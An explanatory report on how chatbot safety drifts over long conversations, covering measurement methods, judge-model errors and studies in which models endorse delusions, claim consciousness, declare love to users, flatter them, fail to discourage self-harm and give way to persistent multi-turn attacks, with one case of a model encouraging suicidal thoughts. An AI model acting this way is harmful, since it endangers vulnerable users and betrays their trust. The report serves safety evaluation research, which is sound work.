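Two hypothetical models are each tested in 100 conversations of 100 replies. Model A gives one unsafe reply in each of 40 conversations. Model B gives unsafe replies in only ten conversations, but gives 20 in a row in each.

| Result | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 0.4% | 2% | A |
| Conversations with any failure | 40% | 10% | B |
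| Average replies before first failure, up to 100 | 80 | 91 | B |
| Unsafe replies in a row after a failure | 1 | 20 | A |

The average in the third row includes conversations that never fail, which count as 100. Among failing conversations only, the first failure comes on average at reply 51 for A and reply 11 for B, so A looks safer again. The average over all conversations is called restricted mean survival time, and it can be used even when too few conversations fail for a median to be calculated. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used it for a test in which models could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Models took the small reward in about one run in six, and the average wait across all runs was 16.47 steps.

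The right measure depends on the harm. One reply with instructions for suicide may be enough to lead to a death, so the share of conversations with any failure matters most. Flattery probably does more damage when it continues, so the rate per reply and the time to recovery are more useful. These measures all depend on the cutoff for an unsafe reply. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which presents a method for training safer models, counts a failure when a score falls below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and repeats the analysis with other cutoffs to check that the comparison holds.

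DelusionEval is a replay test, which gives a model a fixed earlier conversation and scores only its next reply. Such a test can detect drift by measuring the rate of harm per reply at different conversation lengths. But because the model's reply never becomes part of the later conversation, the test cannot show whether the model would recover from its own mistake.

### When the judge model makes mistakes

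Long tests produce too many replies for people to grade, so most researchers use a judge model, a language model that scores replies against a written standard. If r is the true rate of unsafe replies, s the share of them that the judge flags, and f the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake, then

measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. If 0.5% of replies are unsafe, and a judge catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, the measured rate is 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate. False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If turns are independent, the judge will flag at least one reply in 91% of 100-turn conversations, although only 39% contain a real failure.

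Researchers who know s and f can recover the true rate:

r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating both from replies that people have also graded, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the margin of error. The correction works only if the judge flags some failures, because no formula can recover them from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of multi-turn conversations that flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

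A judge with steady error rates can still reveal the direction of a trend, but one whose accuracy changes with conversation length can make a stable model appear to drift or hide real drift. Suppose the true rate of unsafe replies is 5% at every length and the judge catches 90% of them. If its false alarms rise from 1% in short conversations to 5% in long ones, the measured rate climbs from 5.5% to 9.3%, and the model appears to deteriorate. If false alarms instead stay at 1% but the judge catches only 50% of unsafe replies in long conversations, the measured rate drops to 3.5% and the model appears to improve. Correcting the long-conversation results with error rates from short conversations does not fix this. In the first case, the corrected rate is still 9.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same bias when researchers compare two models using one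 shared set of error rates.

Judges may not get worse with length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the effect of length on accuracy varied between datasets, though it studied long answers, not long conversations. Some judges reject long inputs altogether. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), one rejected 72 of 243 items as too long. If researchers record missing scores as safe, the curve will fall at the lengths they want to study.

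Scores also depend on how much of a conversation the judge reads at once. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams conducted by a chatbot, in which a model updated its grade after each turn and gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. A different model that read each transcript as a whole gave the top grade to only two. The researchers then had the original model grade whole transcripts and found that the grading method explained the difference. In DelusionEval, the judge reads all the earlier messages in each sample, so its input grows with the conversation. Showing it only the last few turns would keep the input from growing, but the judge might then miss that "the trip" in turn 200 refers to a suicide plan from turn 20.

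The best safeguard is to check the judge against people at every length. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) did this for voice conversations of up to 20 minutes. Five people scored every minute of 15 conversations per model, and their ratings followed the same trends as the judge's. Another check is to place an unsafe turn at different points in otherwise safe dialogues and compare the judge's scores, as *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) does. The human raters in that study also made mistakes, marking about 15% of the safe dialogues as unsafe.

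Such checks take a lot of human work when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, researchers need about 600 replies that people have graded as safe, and the judge must flag none of them. Showing this separately at five conversation lengths would take about 3,000 replies.

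## Testing a model at increasing conversation length

Once researchers have a unit of exposure, a definition of harm and a judge they have checked, they can measure drift by sending a model the same message after conversations of different lengths and comparing the replies. Four research groups published tests of longer conversations in 2026. Some models became less safe as the conversation grew, and others became safer.

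### How to run the test

A basic test has five steps.

1. Choose the outcome and the test messages, such as 20 messages that hint at suicidal thoughts.
2. Choose the lengths. Lengths that grow by a roughly constant factor, such as 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 turns, can reveal both early and late changes.
3. Place each test message after every length of the same conversation. Start from a fresh copy each time, so that one test reply cannot influence the next.
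4. Generate several replies at each point, because a model can answer the same text differently on each run. Record the model version, the date and the settings.
5. Score the replies, if possible without showing the judge which length each one came from, and compare each conversation with itself.

Researchers need about 290 independent replies at each length for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 30% to 41% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the same conversation at different lengths can lower that number. Generating ten replies to one conversation helps much less than generating one reply to each of ten conversations, because replies to the same text tend to fail together.

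Long tests also take a lot of computation, because the model has to process the whole conversation again for every reply. In a conversation of 100 turns with 300 tokens each, scoring a reply after every turn means processing about 1.5 million tokens, while scoring only after turns 10, 30 and 100 means processing 42,000.

The earlier conversation can come from a replay, a fixed script or a simulated user. A replay test uses a finished conversation, either real or acted out by a researcher. With a fixed script, researchers write all the user's messages in advance, and the tested model's replies become part of the conversation. A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's messages, responding to each of the tested model's replies.

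| Design | Cost | Realism | Privacy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Low per test, but real chats take long to collect and clean | Can use real users' words, but the earlier replies usually come from another model | A serious problem with real chats | High, since every model gets the same history |
| Fixed script | Moderate, since the model must write every reply | The user never reacts to what the model writes | No personal data needed | The user's messages are the same for every model, but the replies differ |
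| Simulated user | High, since models write both sides | The user reacts, but may not behave like a person for long | No personal data needed | Low, since each conversation takes its own course |

The design also affects what a rise in failures means. In a replay test, it shows that the model responds worse to the longer text. With a simulated user, the rise may instead come from the simulated user getting better at provoking bad replies.

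### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each, taken from the chats of 18 people. For every user message in an excerpt, the tested model gets the real conversation up to that point and writes one reply. A judge model checks the reply for one of 16 behaviours. Some are delusional, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, and others concern the relationship with the user, such as declaring love.

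To measure the effect of length, Moore and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation placed before each excerpt. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without added messages and in 41.1% with 350 added messages, or about 175 turns.

A longer history may also contain more bad replies from the original chatbot, which the tested model might simply imitate. To allow for this, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression with both factors:

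y = α + β₁ × (N / 100) + β₂ × (p / 0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the behaviour. The starting level is α, and ε is the error. The coefficient β₁ is the change per 100 added messages when p stays the same.

| Group of behaviours | Change per 100 added messages |
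|---|---|
| Relationship, such as declaring love | About 6 percentage points more |
| Delusional, such as endorsing a delusion | About 4 points more |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | About 4 points less |
| Sycophancy, such as exaggerated praise | No clear change |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | No clear change |

GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated harm on the short excerpts (0.7% of replies for violence and none for self-harm), so a small effect on that group would be hard to detect. In three of the other groups, length still had an effect even with the control for earlier replies. But the control covers only earlier replies of the same kind. The user's distress may also grow over a conversation, and separating its effect from that of length requires other controls.

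The equation also assumes that every 100 messages have the same effect. At 4 points per 100 messages, adding 350 messages would reduce discouragement of harm by 14 points, which is fairly close to the 11-point change for self-harm. But discouragement could also fall quickly at first and then level off, with the same average slope.

A more serious problem is that only long conversations can supply long contexts. An excerpt that starts at the 30th message of a chat has only 29 earlier messages, so it can't be tested with 350. Moore and colleagues left such excerpts out of the 350-message condition but kept them in the baseline, so the 30.0% and the 41.1% come from different sets of conversations.

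Leaving out short conversations could create a rise even if length had no effect. Suppose half the baseline replies came from short conversations with a failure rate of 18.9%, and half from long ones with a rate of 41.1%. The baseline failure rate would be 30.0%, and leaving out the short conversations would raise it to 41.1%. For delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, Moore and colleagues also plotted results from a constant set of excerpts, which avoids this problem. They show no such plot for self-harm, where the baseline consists of 40 excerpts from only six people.

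Using a model to judge the replies adds some uncertainty. Moore and colleagues report a human-judge agreement of κ = 0.566 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) from the earlier validation of their scoring method. On the 16 behaviours in DelusionEval, the judge, GPT-5.1, had an agreement of 0.509 and matched the human majority on 79.8% of items. If its error rates were the same at every conversation length, the measured change would be smaller than the true one, but the paper does not report whether agreement varied with length.

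The tested model also has to continue a conversation it might never have got into. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote about 64% of the original replies in the excerpts. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, 50.3% of its replies showed the delusional behaviour in question, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. They expected a drop because they had selected excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt would usually look more normal. The replay also leaves out the original product's instructions and memory, which may explain some of the gap.

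To protect the participants, the team ran software that replaced names and other identifying details. Eight researchers then read the excerpts and removed what the software had missed. The team could not reliably remove identifying details from hundreds of added messages, so it has not released the long histories, and other groups cannot repeat the length test on the same data. One run on the short excerpts cost between $34 and $228 in computing per model, including the judge, and 28 runs with GPT-5.4 cost $1,854.

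### One history for five models

A researcher can avoid the privacy problem by acting out the history. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used a conversation in which a researcher talked to GPT-5 Instant as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. The history has 116 turns and about 30,000 tokens. The paper refers to "user and LLM conversation turns", which suggests that it counts each message separately. If so, the history has 58 turns in the sense used here.

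In December 2025, the researchers sent test messages to five models with no conversation history, after the first 50 turns of the conversation, and after all 116. Each model got the same 12 messages at every length, including one about stopping psychiatric medication and one about withdrawing from family. Four more messages made sense only after the full history. People scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as questioning it or referring Lee to outside help.

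| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Riskier, but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Riskier |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Riskier, with fewer protective replies |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More protective |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | More protective and slightly less risky |

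GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. When asked about consciousness, GPT-4o said it was not conscious with no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" after the full history. Grok 4.1 Fast's risk score had less room to rise because it was already 1.65 with no history.

For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, the same history had the opposite effect. A long record of delusional talk can lead a model to continue in the same way, but it also contains more evidence that the user is unwell. The safer models often used the established relationship to help them intervene. They took responsibility for earlier mistakes in the conversation so that Lee would not feel betrayed by the change of direction.

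Across all five models, a longer history raised risk but had no significant effect on safety. But safety fell for GPT-4o and rose for the two safer models, so researchers should plot each model separately before pooling the results.

The study does not separate length from severity. At turn 50, Lee and the chatbot were discussing odd perceptions as possible signs of a simulation. By turn 116, the chatbot had a name and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality. A conversation of the same length about gardening might have had no effect.

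Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply for each combination of model, length and message. They generated five more replies in two cases, and these were largely consistent with the originals. The people who scored the replies didn't know which model had written them, but they knew how much history each model had received, so their expectations may have affected the scores.

These results can be consistent with DelusionEval, where a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, discouraged harm less often as the history grew, because the tests differ. Lee's messages describe a single, increasingly obvious delusion, and the test messages that follow are alarming. In a real chat, a message about suicide may follow hundreds of messages about other things. A model could respond well to an obvious build-up and still miss a warning sign in a long, mixed conversation.

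### One script for fifteen models

In the two replay tests, researchers chose the points at which to test the model. A fixed script can instead show when a model changes its approach to a user who is gradually getting worse. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one message a day, in a single conversation with each model.

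The user first mentions stress at work and asks whether companies track his data. By day 10, he asks whether people like him are targets of a coordinated effort to change their thoughts. On day 21, he starts to wonder whether the chatbot is different from other algorithms, and by day 30 he is convinced that it is on his side.

Four trained psychology students rated every reply on a four-stage scale. At stage 1, the model treats the message as an ordinary question about technology. At stage 3, it first describes the user's state in clinical terms, and at stage 4 that view is settled. The table gives the first day the median rating reached stage 3, the start of the first run of at least three days at stage 4, and the first day the model advised the user to talk to it less or stop.

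| Model | First clinical description | Stable clinical view | First advice to step away | Midpoint of fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 21 | Never | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 24 | Never | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 22 | 21 | 20.9 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22 | 27 | 22 | 21.1 |
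| GPT-4o | 22 | 25 | 28 | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 27 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 26 | Never | Never | Curve does not fit |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | Never | 29 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | Never | Not fitted |

The midpoints come from a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

m(t) = 1 + (L − 1) / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₅₀)))

Here m(t) is the stage on day t, L is the highest stage the curve approaches, t₅₀ is the day it is halfway there, and k is its steepness. The curve takes about 4.4/k days to go from 10% to 90% of its rise. For Claude Opus 4.1, k was 10.4, so the change took less than half a day, which means it happened between one message and the next. For Claude Opus 4.5, k was 0.53 and the change took about eight days. For GPT-5.1 Instant, k was 0.15, so the same change would take about 29 days.

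The messages also become more alarming each day, so these curves can't be attributed to length alone. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o all first used clinical terms on day 21 or 22, just when the user began to suspect that the chatbot was special. Something in those messages may have triggered the change, and might have done so even on day 1.

A clinical description can come too early. Sterna and colleagues call Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature because by day 3 the user had reported only stress, a bad night and worries about being watched. A clinical description also doesn't guarantee protective advice. GPT-5.1 Instant's clinical description was stable by day 21, but the model never advised the user to step away from the chatbot, even though the chatbot had become part of his delusion. The Claude 4.5 models gave that advice on 23 to 28 of the 30 days.

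By then, though, the conversation had become unrealistic. The scripted user continued as if he had not read the replies, while a real person told every day to stop using a chatbot might argue, leave or get help. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on day 30, using a feature that Anthropic had introduced to protect the model's welfare.

The raters agreed well on the stages (Krippendorff's α = 0.76, where 1 is perfect), but much less on some other ratings, such as emotional support (0.35). Each model went through the script only once, so the published margins of error for the midpoints cover disagreement between raters but not variation between runs of the same model. Even without that variation, the margin for GPT-5.1 Thinking runs from day 2.4 to day 22.9.

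### A user who never gives up

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested how well refusals hold up under constant pressure. They used a language model to play a hostile user who pursued one harmful request for the whole conversation, either for medical guidance that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about weapons. They tested three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. In each conversation, the same model played both sides, so neither side was more capable.

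Salmani and Lewis measured length as "depth", the number of messages after the opening request, so depth 101 is the chatbot's 51st reply. For the first 11 messages, they generated two versions of every message, which gave 2,048 possible paths through each conversation. Longer conversations have too many paths to generate them all, so they sampled 2,500 long conversations for each combination of model and request. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply.

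| Depth | Chatbot's reply | Safe replies across the six combinations | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 85–100% | 96% |
| 11 | 6th | 38–61% | 49% |
| 101 | 51st | 15–44% | 31% |

The average fell by about 47 percentage points over the five replies after the first, and by less than 20 over the next 45. A test that compared only the first reply with the 51st would show the fall but not that most of it came early.

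Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the hostile user's messages. These generally became milder as the conversation went on, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse, so harsher messages do not explain the whole decline. Earlier concessions may make later ones more likely. However, the classifier may label a mild follow-up, such as a request for more detail, as safe even when it serves a harmful goal. Salmani and Lewis therefore do not claim that length alone caused the decline.

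The percentages are a poor guide to what ordinary users would experience. Most people do not spend 50 turns on one harmful request, and someone who got what they wanted would probably stop asking. The simulated user continued after unsafe replies, so those replies stayed in the context. The study also covers only two requests, and no human reviewers checked the classifier's labels. Its results are most relevant to deliberate misuse, and they show that a safe first reply is weak evidence that the 51st will also be safe.

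### The companies' own tests

AI companies have access to far more chatbot conversations than universities, but their published results contain little detail about conversation length. The most direct evidence is the graph OpenAI published in October 2025 with its claim of over 95% reliability in long conversations. Morrin and colleagues describe the underlying test as 40 turns long. OpenAI did not say how many conversations the test contained or how it defined reliability.

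OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day, reports scores by subject but not by conversation length. On difficult conversations about self-harm instructions, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy rose from 80.5% for the August version of GPT-5 to 89.0% for the October version. The 95% doesn't show that the model is safer in long conversations, because the two tests used different conversations and perhaps different standards. Clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so these scores depend partly on the grading rules.

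Anthropic published more figures in December 2025, in *Protecting the wellbeing of our users*. It tested its models on single messages about suicide and self-harm and on conversations with several turns. It also had the models continue real conversations that users had with older Claude models and shared through a feedback button.

| Appropriate responses about suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
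|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Conversations with several turns | 86% | 78% | 56% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 91% | 73% | 36% |

The models' single-message scores are nearly identical, but their scores differ by up to 55 points when they have to continue a real conversation. A developer who looked only at the single-message scores would have thought Opus 4.1 almost as safe as its successors. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit, likewise warned in a risk assessment of chatbots for teenagers that strong single-turn performance hides failures over several turns.

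The drop from the first row to the second is not due to length alone. In the longer conversations, Anthropic also checked whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing, so there were more ways to fail. Morrin and colleagues infer that these conversations had 15 turns, but Anthropic reports only one overall score per model, which doesn't show whether the failures came early or late in the conversation.

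Anthropic ran a similar replay test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not limit this test to conversations in which the older model had behaved badly, so the scores are not directly comparable with those for suicide and self-harm. Anthropic attributes the low scores partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. In another test, where a second Claude model played the user for dozens of exchanges, all three models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. Opus 4.5 thus did well when it had written the replies from the start, but rarely corrected course when an older model had written the earlier ones.

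More recent company tests include conversations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes test sets of difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It reports significant gains on all of these sets, but its account of them does not break down the results by conversation length.

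The card also states that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to bypass its safeguards better than its predecessor, "including across longer trajectories". The card's multi-turn test uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and results are reported by number of attacks. The model passes at n attacks only if it resists all n. The test therefore measures accumulation, and a pass rate that falls as the number of attacks increases is not evidence of drift within a conversation.

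### Models that companies have since replaced

Companies have already replaced many of the models in these studies. In 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which Nicholls and colleagues included as a historical baseline. GPT-5.4, the only model in DelusionEval's length test, dates from March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4's successors in July, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, only three months after Opus 4.5.

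DelusionEval provides some evidence about newer versions of the models that Nicholls and colleagues tested, but only on the short excerpts. On the excerpts selected to test whether a model endorses a delusion, Grok 4.20 endorsed it in 62.3% of replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.3% and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. The earlier study's average risk scores put the four developers in the same order if GPT-5.2 Instant, rather than the older GPT-4o, represents OpenAI. Moore and colleagues varied length only for GPT-5.4, so it is unknown whether the other newer models respond to longer histories as the earlier versions did.

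Other researchers can fairly easily run a new model through the same three lengths, because Nicholls and colleagues have published the full conversation with Lee, the test messages and the scoring instructions. The three models that Salmani and Lewis tested remain available, since a company cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. However, Salmani and Lewis withheld their two requests and the conversations to limit misuse, so other groups can repeat their method but not the exact test.

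## Separating length from what the conversation contains

In most long tests, as in the conversation with Lee, the user's state and the chatbot's replies change as the number of turns grows. If a model does worse near the end, the cause may be either of these changes, the length of the text, or all three.

Which remedy will work depends partly on why a model becomes less safe in long conversations. If it gives less weight to its safety instructions as the conversation grows, the company can repeat them. If it copies its own earlier concessions, correcting those replies should help more. A cap on conversation length might work in both cases, but it would do little for a user who reaches the dangerous subject by turn 5.

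### Opening instructions that lose their hold

Companies usually place instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots keep following such instructions in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two chatbots instructions and had them talk to each other. Popular models of the time, including LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

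Part of the explanation may be attention, which is how a model weights each earlier piece of text when it computes the next one. A system prompt of 200 tokens makes up a fifth of a 1,000-token context but less than 1% of a 30,000-token one. Li and colleagues found evidence that attention to the instructions decays over long exchanges, and proposed a correction that compared favourably with two alternatives.

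These models are now very old, and two chatbots talking to each other may drift for reasons that don't apply when a person talks to a chatbot. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever mode its training reinforced most. A simple check on a current model is to repeat the system prompt just before the test message. If failures stay as frequent, fading instructions are probably not the main cause.

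### Copying earlier replies

Language models learn to continue text, so a history full of bad replies may make another bad reply more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with arithmetic, where the right answer is never in doubt. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

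Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with no errors in the history, which suggests that length has an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and since the turn was the same in every version, the errors must have caused the extra loss. Larger models were no less prone to this extra loss, but models that reason before they answer were unaffected by earlier mistakes.

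The effect of length also depends on how hard each turn is. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a written counter that rose by one at each step, and the counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

These results concern arithmetic mistakes, so they may not carry over to conversations about mental health, where the mistake is agreeing with a delusion. Copying is also unlikely to be the whole explanation in DelusionEval, where length still mattered after controlling for earlier replies of the same kind.

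### Agreeing with a familiar user

A longer conversation also gives the model more information about the user, which may make the model more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students each use a chatbot for about two weeks in one continuous conversation. The conversations averaged 90 student messages and 34,416 tokens.

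The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A judge model counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's own chats, and with neutral filler of the same length, made up of unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks.

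| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with neutral filler | Change with the student's own chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points |

For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, filler with nothing about the student had about the same effect as the student's own chats, so familiarity with the user explains little of the rise in these two models. For Llama 4 Scout, the student's chats added another 10 points. But that model produced nonsense after 55% of the filler histories and 38% of the real ones. The researchers excluded those cases, so the model's two figures come from different sets of histories. With the student's chats, the rise for Claude Sonnet 4 was only 2 points, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

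The students also rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the models a student's history made no significant difference on average. The match was closer only when the history had allowed the model to infer the student's politics accurately, so for this kind of sycophancy the content of the history mattered more than its presence. The histories ranged from about 4,400 to 116,000 tokens, but the regression had no term for length, so the study does not show how the effect varies with length.

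Some users argue with a chatbot rather than only confide in it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model used a set persuasion technique, such as presenting relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its position in up to 72.7% of cases.

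Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. The models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off, but the actions they chose in related tasks kept changing as the conversation grew. A test that measured only stated positions would have missed the later change in behaviour.

In another experiment, the models read political texts, and their answers shifted towards the politics of what they had read. Length alone can't explain this, because long conservative and progressive texts shifted answers in opposite directions. With conservative texts, the shift generally grew between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, it usually came early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive.

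To find out which content mattered, the researchers hid the sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and also in 90% when up to 200 relevant sentences per question were hidden. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than particular facts. That fits the Grok 4 results but is less clear for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose results moved in both directions. The study did not include neutral text of the same length, so it cannot show how often the models would have changed their answers anyway.

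### Moving away from the assistant character

Companies train a model to play a helpful, harmless assistant, but the same model can play many other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the difference between the assistant and other characters inside three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from those for the ordinary assistant. The result is a direction, the "assistant axis", which they can use to measure how assistant-like any reply is.

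Next, they used other models to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing. They moved much further away in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. Conversations on all four subjects had the same maximum length, so the number of turns alone cannot account for the difference.

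The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, a model that has drifted during a conversation about grief should move back when the user asks for help with a spreadsheet. However, most conversations stay on one subject, so the latest message also reflects the ones before it. A better test would ask the same spreadsheet question after conversations in which the model drifted and after ones in which it didn't.

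In general, the further a model was from the assistant character after one turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer on the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance does not always mean danger, since an angel character and a demon character were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon answered harmful questions more often.

Lu and colleagues also intervened directly by setting a floor on how far the activations could move:

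h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation at one layer, v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the floor. If the position is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise it changes nothing. Applying the formula at several layers cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. That is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour, but the 60% was measured on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. The evidence for long conversations is a few case studies. In one, Llama 3.3 70B gradually came to encourage a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and the floor reduced this behaviour.

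### Losing accuracy in long contexts

A model may get worse at using information just because its input is longer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with irrelevant text in between. They also asked the models to repeat the problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it. When the input was extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could repeat 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

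Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. This is the clearest evidence that length alone has an effect, but the size of the effect varied widely. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems, while a Gemini model gained 6. A chatbot with this weakness might quote a user's earlier mention of suicide and still fail to take it into account.

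Splitting information across turns can lower a model's performance more than conversation length does. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as coding and maths and revealed them piece by piece. In one problem, the simulated user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and later adds that he can make 20 snowballs an hour and that some of them melt. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at the start. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop.

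Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces. The two models they tested already did worse with two pieces, and more pieces made little further difference. If they had compared only one turn with eight, the drop would have looked like a gradual decline with length.

In many of these conversations, the model guessed the missing details, answered too early and then relied on its own wrong answer. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the full instruction at the start, 59.1 in these conversations, and 76.6 when the user repeated all the information at the end. Repeating the information therefore recovered only about half the loss.

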